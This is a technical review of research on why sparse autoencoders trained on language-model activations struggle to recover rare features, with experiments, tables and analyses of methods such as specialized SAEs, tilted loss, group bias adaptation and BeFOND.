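This experiment shows how an SAE divides scarce latents, which is the question the capacity-allocation model addresses. It doesn't isolate rarity, because even the most common group has fewer than half as many latents as atoms. The rarest atoms are also not very rare. With an exponent of 1, each is active in about 1 in 290 samples, or about 340 of the 100,000 training examples.

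A score of 0.74 is also weak evidence that the SAE found any particular atom. The data have only 20 dimensions, so even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random atoms.

A second experiment used 50,000 groups of eight atoms. The group frequencies followed a flattened version of Zipf's law up to rank 40,000 and then fell very steeply. In SAEs with 1,000 or 10,000 latents, latents that fired more often matched more closely between runs, but this relationship was weak in SAEs with 80 or 160 latents.

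Rarity is only one of several possible reasons for this pattern. With 100,000 training examples, about four-fifths of the groups would appear less than once on average. Even the largest SAE has only 10,000 latents for 400,000 atoms. Each sample also contains all eight atoms of one group, so the atoms in a group are always active together. If their coefficients are independent and normally distributed, as in the paper's basic model, many different sets of eight directions produce the same distribution of samples, so no method could identify the individual atoms, however common the group.

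The features in SynthSAEBench are correlated as well as Zipfian, so either property could explain why a feature is not recovered. A cleaner test would combine power-law frequencies with independent activations and one latent per atom.

### Agreement between runs in language models

For language models, the usual quality scores are poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping every decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With 160 active latents, this constraint lowered the variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE only from 85% to 79%. The interpretability score of a BatchTopK SAE fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. An SAE can therefore score well even when its decoder columns stay close to their random starting directions, so researchers compare separate training runs to check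 whether individual latents are reliable.

*Position* makes this comparison for Pythia-160M. Its TopK SAEs each had 16,384 latents, with 20 active per token, and were trained on 500 million tokens from different random initializations. The table groups matched pairs of latents by the lower of their two firing frequencies. The counts in the second column follow from the frequencies.

| Activations per million tokens | Activations in 500 million tokens | Pairs | Average cosine |
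|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 50–1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 1,200–27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 27,000–600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 600,000–13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 13–296 million | 33 | 0.96 |

Agreement clearly rises with frequency, and the paper finds the same trend in three other designs. Latents with similar directions also tend to respond to similar things. A language model described what each latent responds to, then rated how alike the two descriptions in each pair were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

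But the trend doesn't show that rarity causes disagreement. Part of it comes from grouping each pair of matched latents by the lower of their two frequencies. Unrelated latents often have different frequencies, so using the lower one puts the pair in a rarer group. Properly matched latents have similar frequencies, so the choice affects them less. Causation could also run the other way, since a latent may fire rarely because training left it pointing in a useless direction.

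Most of the disagreement comes from the more common latents. The two rarest groups contain 16% of the pairs and account for about 26% of the total shortfall from a cosine of 1, while the middle group accounts for about 59%. Latents in the middle group fired at least 27,000 times each, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

Agreement also depends on the SAE's design. On the same model and text, it averaged 0.82 for TopK, 0.77 for BatchTopK, 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty. Each design used the settings that gave it the highest agreement. The language model's features are the same in every case, so their frequencies can't explain the gap. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU reached 0.74, close to TopK's 0.79, so the differences between designs depend partly on the model.

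### Different random starts

A study by Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Position*, found even less agreement between random starts, with standard SAEs sometimes sharing only about 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible explanation from Gerasimov and co-authors. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that different runs reproduce. The runs seem to find the same subspaces but different directions within them.

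Many of the unstable latents could be rare, since rare latents contribute little to reconstruction. But latents that fire often and weakly also contribute little, so this result doesn't establish a link between instability and frequency. More examples should help if the runs differ only because each had too few examples of a rare feature, but they won't make the runs agree if several sets of directions fit the data equally well, as when two atoms always occur together.

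### Agreement with a run on more data

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched latents to the reference SAE separately by encoder direction and by decoder direction. A latent has a consistent counterpart if both matchings pick the same reference latent. It is a strict match if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7.

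The first four rows of the table give the percentage of latents in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The last row is for a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents, 80 of them active per token, and shows how well the language model predicts the next token from the SAE's reconstruction. 100% means as well as with the original activations, and 0% means as badly as with the activations set to zero.

| | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
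|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, consistent counterpart | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% | Reference |
| BatchTopK, strict match | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% | Reference |
| ReLU, consistent counterpart | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% | Reference |
| ReLU, strict match | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% | Reference |
| BatchTopK, prediction recovered | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

Prediction is nearly as good after 5 million tokens as after 500 million, although hardly any BatchTopK latents match strictly. Many point only roughly towards their counterparts, with an average decoder cosine of 0.45. The other two language models show the same pattern. At 50 million tokens, 18% of BatchTopK latents match strictly for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Pythia-160M. The match rate depends heavily on the threshold. For Qwen3-8B at 5 million tokens, it falls from 34% at a threshold of 0.3 to 1% at 0.7.

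Most of the unmatched latents probably stand for features that appear often in the 5 million tokens. The BatchTopK SAEs have at most about 65,000 latents, with at least 80 active per token, so the average latent fires at least 6,000 times in that sample. Under Zipf's law with frequencies capped at 1, even the rarest would fire about 600 times, while averaging with known supports would need only about 76 appearances to reach a cosine of 0.7. Bursts should matter less than usual here, because the 5 million tokens are a random 1% of a much longer stream and so come from many documents. The measured tail is steeper than Zipf's law, so some latents are rarer than estimated here, but they can hardly make up 98% of the dictionary.

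Incomplete training is a more likely cause. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed and used each selected activation once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, their latents had less time to align with the correct directions.

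Feature splitting may also contribute. One standard test measures feature absorption, in which the latent for a general feature fails to fire because other latents perform part of its function. In the ReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, absorption was worse after 500 million tokens than at any smaller token budget. If the longer run split broad features into narrower ones, a broad latent from a shorter run would have no exact counterpart in the longer run, even if its feature were common. The BatchTopK SAEs showed no clear difference in absorption.

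The reference SAE is not the ground truth either. In *Position*, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 with each other, so some disagreement remains even with equal amounts of data. However, the runs that Ghosh and colleagues compare may have shared their random starting weights. In two of the three example pairs in their paper, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. A shared start could make the runs agree more than independent ones would.

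The experiment shows that latents keep becoming more reproducible with more data long after prediction has nearly stopped improving. It measures agreement only between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether rare latents improve more slowly than common ones.

### A consistency theorem without a rate

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the data ends up with the same directions as one trained on all of it, as the total amount of data N goes to infinity. They make four assumptions:

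- Both runs use the same architecture and minimize the same expected loss.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss, uniformly over all possible SAEs.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on its sample as the data grow.
- All SAEs that minimize the expected loss have the same directions, up to order, and any SAE with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

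The proof is short. Let a be the largest gap between the average loss on the sample and the expected loss, and let η be the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. The trained SAE's expected loss is then at most

2a + η

above the minimum. By the fourth assumption, an SAE whose directions are off by at least ε has an expected loss at least Δ(ε) above the minimum. So once 2a + η is smaller than Δ(ε), the directions must be within ε of the best ones. This holds for both runs, so they are also close to each other.

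The theorem requires only that Δ(ε) is positive, and rare features can make it very small. Turning the decoder column of a feature with frequency p and strength 1 by a small amount ε adds about pε² to the expected loss. So Δ(ε) is at most about p_min·ε², where p_min is the frequency of the rarest feature. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻³ if p_min is 0.1, but 10⁻⁹ if p_min is 10⁻⁷.

If a shrinks as 1/√N and training is perfect, the condition 2a < Δ(ε) requires about 4 million samples in the first case and 4 × 10¹⁸ in the second. This calculation is not part of the theorem, and a sharper proof should need far fewer samples. But it shows why all four assumptions can hold while a rare feature remains out of reach for any realistic amount of data.

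As N goes to infinity, 1% of the data still contains every feature infinitely often, but in a finite dataset it can miss a rare feature entirely. In 500 million tokens, a feature of frequency 10⁻⁷ appears about 50 times, and a random 1% of the tokens has a 61% chance of containing none of those occurrences.

The third and fourth assumptions are also doubtful for real SAEs. Dead latents show that training can stop before reaching the minimum of the loss. If an SAE has more latents than it needs, the spare ones can point in many directions without changing the loss, so the minimum is not unique. Even when all the assumptions hold, the two runs may contain the same error.

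### Choosing activations that are far apart

The theorem covers random samples, but researchers can also choose which activations to keep. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected. This might seem a good way to collect rare features, since they stay rare in a random sample.

In practice, the method mainly selected long vectors. At 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, the selected activations were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream, while random sampling left the average length unchanged. The geometry explains why. The squared distance between two samples y and y′ is

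‖y‖² + ‖y′‖² − 2⟨y, y′⟩.

When two samples share few active features, the last term is small and the distance depends mostly on their lengths. A sample with one rare feature among many common ones is not especially far from the others unless the rare feature is strong.

The SAEs trained on activations chosen by farthest-point sampling reconstructed ordinary text less well than those trained on random samples. For the BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents and 80 active per token, the share of prediction recovered at 5 million tokens was 95.1%, compared with 97.9% for random sampling. Latents from farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons, but this may be partly because fewer latents were active. At 5 million tokens, the same BatchTopK SAE had only 51 active latents per token on the test text after farthest-point sampling, compared with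 80 after random sampling. Among the ReLU SAEs of that width trained on 500 million tokens, the interpretability score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 as the average number of active latents fell from about 1,290 to 84. Higher interpretability after farthest-point sampling is therefore not evidence that the SAEs found more rare features.

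## What makes rare features easier to recover?

Farthest-point sampling selects unusual activations regardless of what they represent. Researchers who know which topic they care about can instead select text about it, so that its features are no longer rare in the training data. Other methods use the same data but change how the SAE learns from it.

### Choosing text in which the feature is common

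If the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/p, raising a feature's frequency from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ cuts it by a factor of 10,000. With five active atoms and a permitted error of 0.1, averaging would need about 500,000 samples instead of 5 billion. Common features also interfere less. If the most common feature still has a frequency of 0.1, it is a hundred times as frequent as the rare one instead of a million times. In the earlier example, the moment statistic needed this ratio to be well below 1,000, so it might find the feature in the selected data but not in the original. An SAE with too few latents also gains more from giving the feature a latent. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm subsamples its data for similar reasons, but it chooses samples using atoms it has already found, not by topic.

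Selection can only concentrate the appearances that a corpus already contains. A corpus of 10 billion tokens has about 1,000 appearances of a feature with frequency 10⁻⁷. A random 10 million of those tokens would contain about one, while a perfect selection of the same size would contain all 1,000, giving a frequency of 10⁻⁴. Reaching 10⁻³ in a selection of that size would take a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Selection saves computation because a search that takes little compute can cover the whole corpus, and only the selected text has to pass through the language model and the SAE.

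Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used this approach in *Decoding Dark Matter* to train "specialized SAEs". They start with an ordinary SAE and use a small seed set of example texts to retrieve related text from a large general corpus. They then fine-tune the SAE on the retrieved text with the ordinary loss.

They compared three ways to select text. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed and gives rarer words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn texts into vectors and ranks them by cosine similarity. TracIn ranks a candidate text z by

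∇L(z) · ∇L(z′),

where L is the SAE's loss and z′ is the seed. A large positive value means that a small training step on z would also lower the loss on the seed. To limit the cost, they computed this only for the 1% of the corpus that one of the other two methods ranked highest.

### Tests of specialized SAEs

The main experiment used an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, trained on web pages. The seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers, and each selection method expanded it to 13.9 million tokens of web text. Fine-tuning took 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens. A comparison SAE was fine-tuned on unselected web text.

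Muhamed and colleagues then measured how well the language model predicted physics text from each SAE's reconstructions, with 60 to 140 latents active per token. Dense retrieval gave better predictions than BM25, and both beat unselected text. TracIn improved the results slightly further. BM25 did much worse on physics instructions, which have a different format from papers. Repeated passes over the seed improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, so the SAE was probably learning the format of the seed. Dense retrieval also beat BM25 in a similar experiment with toxic text.

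Better prediction on physics text could come from common physics features alone, so a second test measured coverage of rare tokens. It used each latent's direction to find the ten output tokens the latent promotes most, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared in at least one of these lists. After dense retrieval, the lists covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This is indirect evidence of recovery, because every latent has ten top tokens whether or not it represents anything, and a latent that promotes a rare word may not fire when a rare concept is present.

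A third test used a classifier that separates professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. SHIFT, an existing method, finds the latents such a classifier depends on and switches off those irrelevant to the task. Muhamed and colleagues chose which latents to switch off with the help of labels from a balanced set. They fine-tuned SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 8 million tokens retrieved with a seed of only five biographies.

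The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The worst group is whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier gets wrong most often.

| SAE | Overall | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
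| Specialized, cut to 4,096 latents | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialized SAE raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier reduced the advantage to 0.5 points. The gain for the smaller SAEs is larger and remains after retraining, which suggests that specialization helps most when latents are scarce. But the comparison doesn't include an SAE given the same extra training on random text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Gender and profession are also not rare features, so although the test shows that an SAE can fit a domain better, it doesn't show that the SAE can find the domain's rarest features.

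Selection helps only with features that someone thought to look for, and the rest stay as rare as before. Even then, a poor seed can miss part of the topic. Selection also changes which features occur together. In a collection of only physics text, a general physics feature would be active almost everywhere, and the SAE could absorb it into the constant offset b_pre. The dictionary may therefore represent rare physics concepts well but miss the broader feature that separates physics from other text.

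### Giving more weight to poorly reconstructed samples

Even in selected text, some features are much rarer than others. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average over a batch of N samples with

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ_n e^(tL_n)),

where L_n is the loss on sample n. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In the gradient, each sample has a weight proportional to e^(tL_n). Suppose 999 samples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 2. The last sample gets 0.1% of the weight in an ordinary average, 13% at t = 5 and 96% at t = 10. The reweighted loss in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by contrast, gives weights to the dimensions of the activation vector.

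The on-off model of SAE capacity shows how much tilting could help a rare feature. If features are independent and there is no sparsity penalty, giving feature i a latent lowers the tilted loss on unlimited data by

(1/t) log(1 + p_i(e^t − 1)).

For t near zero, this is p_i, so a feature of frequency 0.1 counts a million times as much as one of frequency 10⁻⁷. The ratio falls to about 3,500 at t = 10 and to 4.5 at t = 20. The more common feature still takes priority, but a strong tilt makes the SAE much less likely to use a latent for a small improvement to a common feature when it could cover a missing one.

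This calculation is mine, and real training departs from it in two ways. First, researchers apply the tilt within a batch, and with batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature of frequency 10⁻⁷ appears in only about one batch in 2,400. The tilt can strengthen the feature's update in that batch but not in the others. Second, samples can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to rare features. Squared error tends to be larger for longer vectors, so tilting may favor them, as farthest-point sampling did.

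Muhamed and colleagues first tested the idea on an SAE with 64 latents, trained on a tiny language model for children's stories. They set t to a billion, so each step trained almost entirely on the worst sample in the batch. The tilt lowered the maximum error and the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The latents' directions were also more spread out. Accounting for their variation took 40 principal components, compared with 21 without the tilt.

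In the physics experiment, a stronger tilt increased the share of rare tokens that latents promoted, while prediction stayed about as good over the usual range of sparsity. With the tilt, a language model could also predict the latents' activations from short descriptions more accurately. The specialized SAEs trained without a tilt did no better on this test than the comparison SAE.

Muhamed and colleagues say the improvement occurs because the tilt produces broader latents that combine several concepts. Such latents could help detect that something unusual is present, but a latent that fires for several rare features does not recover any of them. High tilts can also make training slower and numerically unstable.

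### Reviving dead latents

Resampling and auxiliary losses deal with dead latents, which have stopped firing. In resampling, the researcher periodically gives dead latents new directions based on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave, so the dead latents receive a gradient again.

Both methods still favor common features, which contribute more to the reconstruction error. Resampling can also erase a rare feature that the SAE has already learned. If each batch has 1,024 samples and a latent is reset after 100 steps without firing, a latent that fires only for a feature of frequency 10⁻⁷ has a 99% chance of not firing in any given 100 steps. In the original study, Bricken and colleagues waited for about 100 million tokens, in which such a feature would appear ten times on average.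 The waiting period needs to be several times longer than 1/p samples, where p is the frequency of the rarest feature that resampling should keep.

### Target firing rates for groups of latents

Another approach is to control how often each latent fires, so that fewer latents die. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) does this with group bias adaptation, in which gradient descent trains the directions as usual but a separate rule sets the biases. Lowering a latent's bias (its entry in b_enc) lowers its input, so it fires less often.

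The method divides the latents into equal groups, each with its own target rate. By default there are ten groups, with targets that fall in equal ratios from 0.1 to 0.001. Every 50 training steps, the rule compares each latent's recent firing rate with its target:

- If the rate is above the target, the rule lowers the bias by a small fraction of the latent's largest recent input.
- If the rate is below one in a million, the rule raises the bias by a small fraction of the average of these largest inputs across the group.
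- Otherwise the bias stays the same.

The rule also keeps every bias between −1 and 0, so that a latent for an unusually common feature can fire more often than its target allows.

The target is therefore an upper limit, and a latent may fire far less often without triggering a correction, so different latents can specialize in features of different frequencies. But a latent for a feature of frequency 10⁻⁷ would count as inactive under the rule, which would raise its bias until the latent also fired on other tokens. The default settings make it harder to learn clean latents for features rarer than about one in a million.

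Chen and colleagues tested unequal frequencies on synthetic data with 384 features in 100 dimensions, half of them common and half rarer. With a single group, recovery of the rarer features dropped sharply once they were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With several groups, the SAE still learned a good share of them when they were less than 0.1 times as frequent. Grouping gave no clear advantage when half the features were weaker rather than rarer.

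They also trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens of either GitHub code or Wikipedia text. At the same sparsity, group bias adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than a sparsity penalty or its single-group version. Separate runs of group bias adaptation agreed with each other more than separate TopK runs did, but in three of four comparisons, runs with the sparsity penalty agreed even more.

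These results provide little evidence about rare features. Chen and colleagues compared only the top 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about 33) of latents, ranked by how strongly or distinctively they fired, partly to keep rarely active latents from influencing the result. The strongest latents could agree well even if rare features were recovered poorly.

### Does the theorem cover a power law?

Chen and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem, which they believe is the first for an SAE training algorithm. The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm with one group, a fixed bias and latents that train independently. The atoms have random Gaussian directions, the coefficients are never negative, and the number of active atoms stays bounded as the dictionary grows. Under these conditions, and with enough latents, each atom ends up with at least one latent close to it after a constant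 number of steps.

The theorem requires every atom's frequency to be at least p_max divided by a power of log m, which excludes a power-law tail. Under Zipf's law, p_max/p_min equals m, which grows faster than any power of log m. With a million atoms, (log m)² is about 190, while the ratio of the frequencies is a million. The theorem therefore allows frequencies to differ by more than a constant factor, which most of the older theorems do not, but the allowed ratio grows only slowly with the size of the dictionary.

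The reason is that common atoms swamp rare ones, as they do in other methods. The proof tracks how closely a latent aligns with its target atom and how much of it points elsewhere. At each step, the ratio of the second to the first can grow by a factor of about p_max/p_i. A few steps are harmless if this factor is small, but not if it is a million. Extending the analysis to several groups, which Chen and colleagues say is straightforward, would not by itself solve the problem, because the condition compares an atom with the most common atom in the data, whatever the latent's target rate.

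Another condition excludes very common atoms. Among the samples that contain atom i, the share that also contain any other given atom must be well below 1/√m. For independent atoms, this share is the other atom's frequency, so p_max must be well below 1/√m, which is 0.001 for a million atoms. In the running example with Zipf's law, about 350 atoms have frequencies above 0.001. In simulations with a single group, recovery fell sharply as the share approached 1/√m.

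The theorem also requires an unrealistic number of latents. With five equally strong atoms per sample and a target rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 10²¹ latents for a million features. The simulations needed at most three latents per feature because a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the error that trains the others, an interaction the theorem does not account for.

### How BeFOND infers codes and updates atoms

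Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, change both the codes and the dictionary update. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. For each sample, it estimates the probability r_i that latent i is active, then revises the estimate in several rounds. Each round calculates the evidence for latent i:

⟨Â_i, y⟩ − ‖Â_i‖²/2 − Σ_{j≠i} ⟨Â_i, Â_j⟩ r_j.

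The first term measures how well the sample matches the latent's direction. The last term subtracts what other latents that are probably active already explain, which reduces interference from common atoms. The method divides the evidence by a constant β and adds it to the latent's log-odds, ln(r_i/(1 − r_i)). The next round starts from the result.

The initial log-odds make it harder for rare latents to fire by mistake. In the first round, a latent with a prior probability p of 0.1 becomes more likely active than not when the evidence exceeds 2.2β. The threshold rises with the logarithm of 1/p, reaching 16.1β at a prior of 10⁻⁷. This protection weakens with each round because the method counts the same evidence again but counts the prior only once.

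The dictionary update resembles the Method of Optimal Directions. For each batch, let Â* be the dictionary that best reconstructs the samples from the estimated codes:

Â* = avg(y rᵀ) E⁻¹,

where E is the average of zzᵀ for on-off codes z that follow the estimated probabilities. Unlike MOD, BeFOND moves Â only part of the way to Â*, and it sets the speed with the inverse of E_p, the corresponding average before the last round. This is a natural-gradient step, which measures a change in the parameters by how much it alters the probabilities that the model assigns to data.

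Vafaii and colleagues prove that if the codes are fixed and E_p equals E, every column moves towards Â* at the same relative rate, whatever its frequency. With gradient descent, the slowest direction takes at least p_max/p_min times as long as the fastest. For the Adam optimizer, which many SAEs use, they find a lower bound of √(p_max/p_min) on a related measure of uneven progress, assuming that the codes are known and Adam's scaling is frozen. For a million atoms under Zipf's law, p_max/p_min is a million, so the lower bound is a million for gradient descent and 1,000 for Adam, compared with a ratio of 1 when the codes are fixed and E_p equals E.

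Under the theorem, small gradients no longer delay learning, but having few examples still causes errors. The theorem describes progress towards the best dictionary for one batch, which may be far from the true dictionary. A batch of 2,048 samples usually contains no examples of a feature with frequency 10⁻⁷. The target for that feature's column then depends entirely on false activations, and if E_p equals E, the column moves towards this wrong target as quickly as other columns move towards theirs. In the actual algorithm, E_p and E can differ, which may reduce the problem.

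### BeFOND on synthetic data

The main synthetic test used SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and one latent per feature. Feature frequencies ranged from 0.0005 to 0.4, and each method trained on about 200 million samples. Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with common SAE designs, in their original form and with changes meant to prevent dead latents. The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs used resampling. The modified BatchTopK SAE reserved a place for each latent's strongest activation in every batch during most of its training. The original and modified versions of BatchTopK and Matryoshka all used an auxiliary loss.

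In the table, the average cosine measures the alignment between matched latents and atoms. Rare-feature F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score for the rarest quarter of the features, where 1 is perfect. The rows for the modified designs show one run each, and the other rows are averages of three runs.

| Method | Dead latents | Average cosine | Rare-feature F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
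| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 149 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 570 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Preventing dead latents makes rare features much easier to recover. Resampling may not explain the whole gain, though, because the modified designs also used different sparsity targets and a learning rate that decayed late in training. Preventing dead latents is also not enough on its own, since the ReLU SAE had fewer dead latents than any of the modified designs but was worse than all of them at detecting rare features.

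Matching pursuit, a classical method that picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution, did almost as well on rare features as the best modified SAE. This suggests that accounting for overlapping atoms helps, even without BeFOND's dictionary update. In a separate test with 4,096 latents and 256 dimensions, letting overlapping latents suppress one another raised the average cosine from 0.28 to 0.69.

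The dictionary update seems to matter too. BeFOND did much better than the other iterative method, which learned its dictionary with Adam. In another comparison, BeFOND reached an average cosine of 0.50 and a rare-feature F1 of 0.28 after 1,000 updates. Versions that used ordinary gradients for the dictionary, or for both the dictionary and the codes, were below both scores after 100,000 updates. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the update rule.

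The features were also divided into five equal groups by frequency. In every group, including the rarest, BeFOND matched more features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 than the original or modified SAEs did, and it detected their activity more accurately. The modified SAEs also improved on the originals in the rare groups, so part of BeFOND's lead over the originals comes from the originals' poor training settings.

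However, the rarest feature in this test appears about 100,000 times in the training data. The most common is only 800 times as frequent, compared with a million times in the running example. So the test shows that a better method can learn features that other methods miss even with plenty of examples, but it doesn't include features with only a few dozen examples.

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B with up to 524,000 latents and 50 million tokens. At that width, classifiers using a single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens. BeFOND's latents were also better for changing one attribute of a concept without changing others. These tests measure how useful the latents are, but they don't measure how well the latents cover the rare tail. BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on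 the same data.

### Appearances that the data lack

A better training rule does not make a rare feature appear more often in the data. In 50 million tokens, a feature of frequency 10⁻⁷ appears about five times on average, and one of frequency 10⁻⁸ has a 61% chance of not appearing at all. With 50 active atoms per token, averaging needs about 87 appearances to reach a cosine of 0.8, which means 870 million tokens for the feature of frequency 10⁻⁷. Subtracting the other active atoms would reduce the number of appearances needed, but some would still be necessary.

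If researchers can name the concept that a rare feature represents, they can retrieve examples of it from a larger corpus. They can also write new text about it, because a language model will produce activations for any text. Writing could supply as many examples as they want, though these examples may share a style or context that the SAE then mixes with the feature. If nobody can name the feature, the only remedy is to collect more ordinary text.
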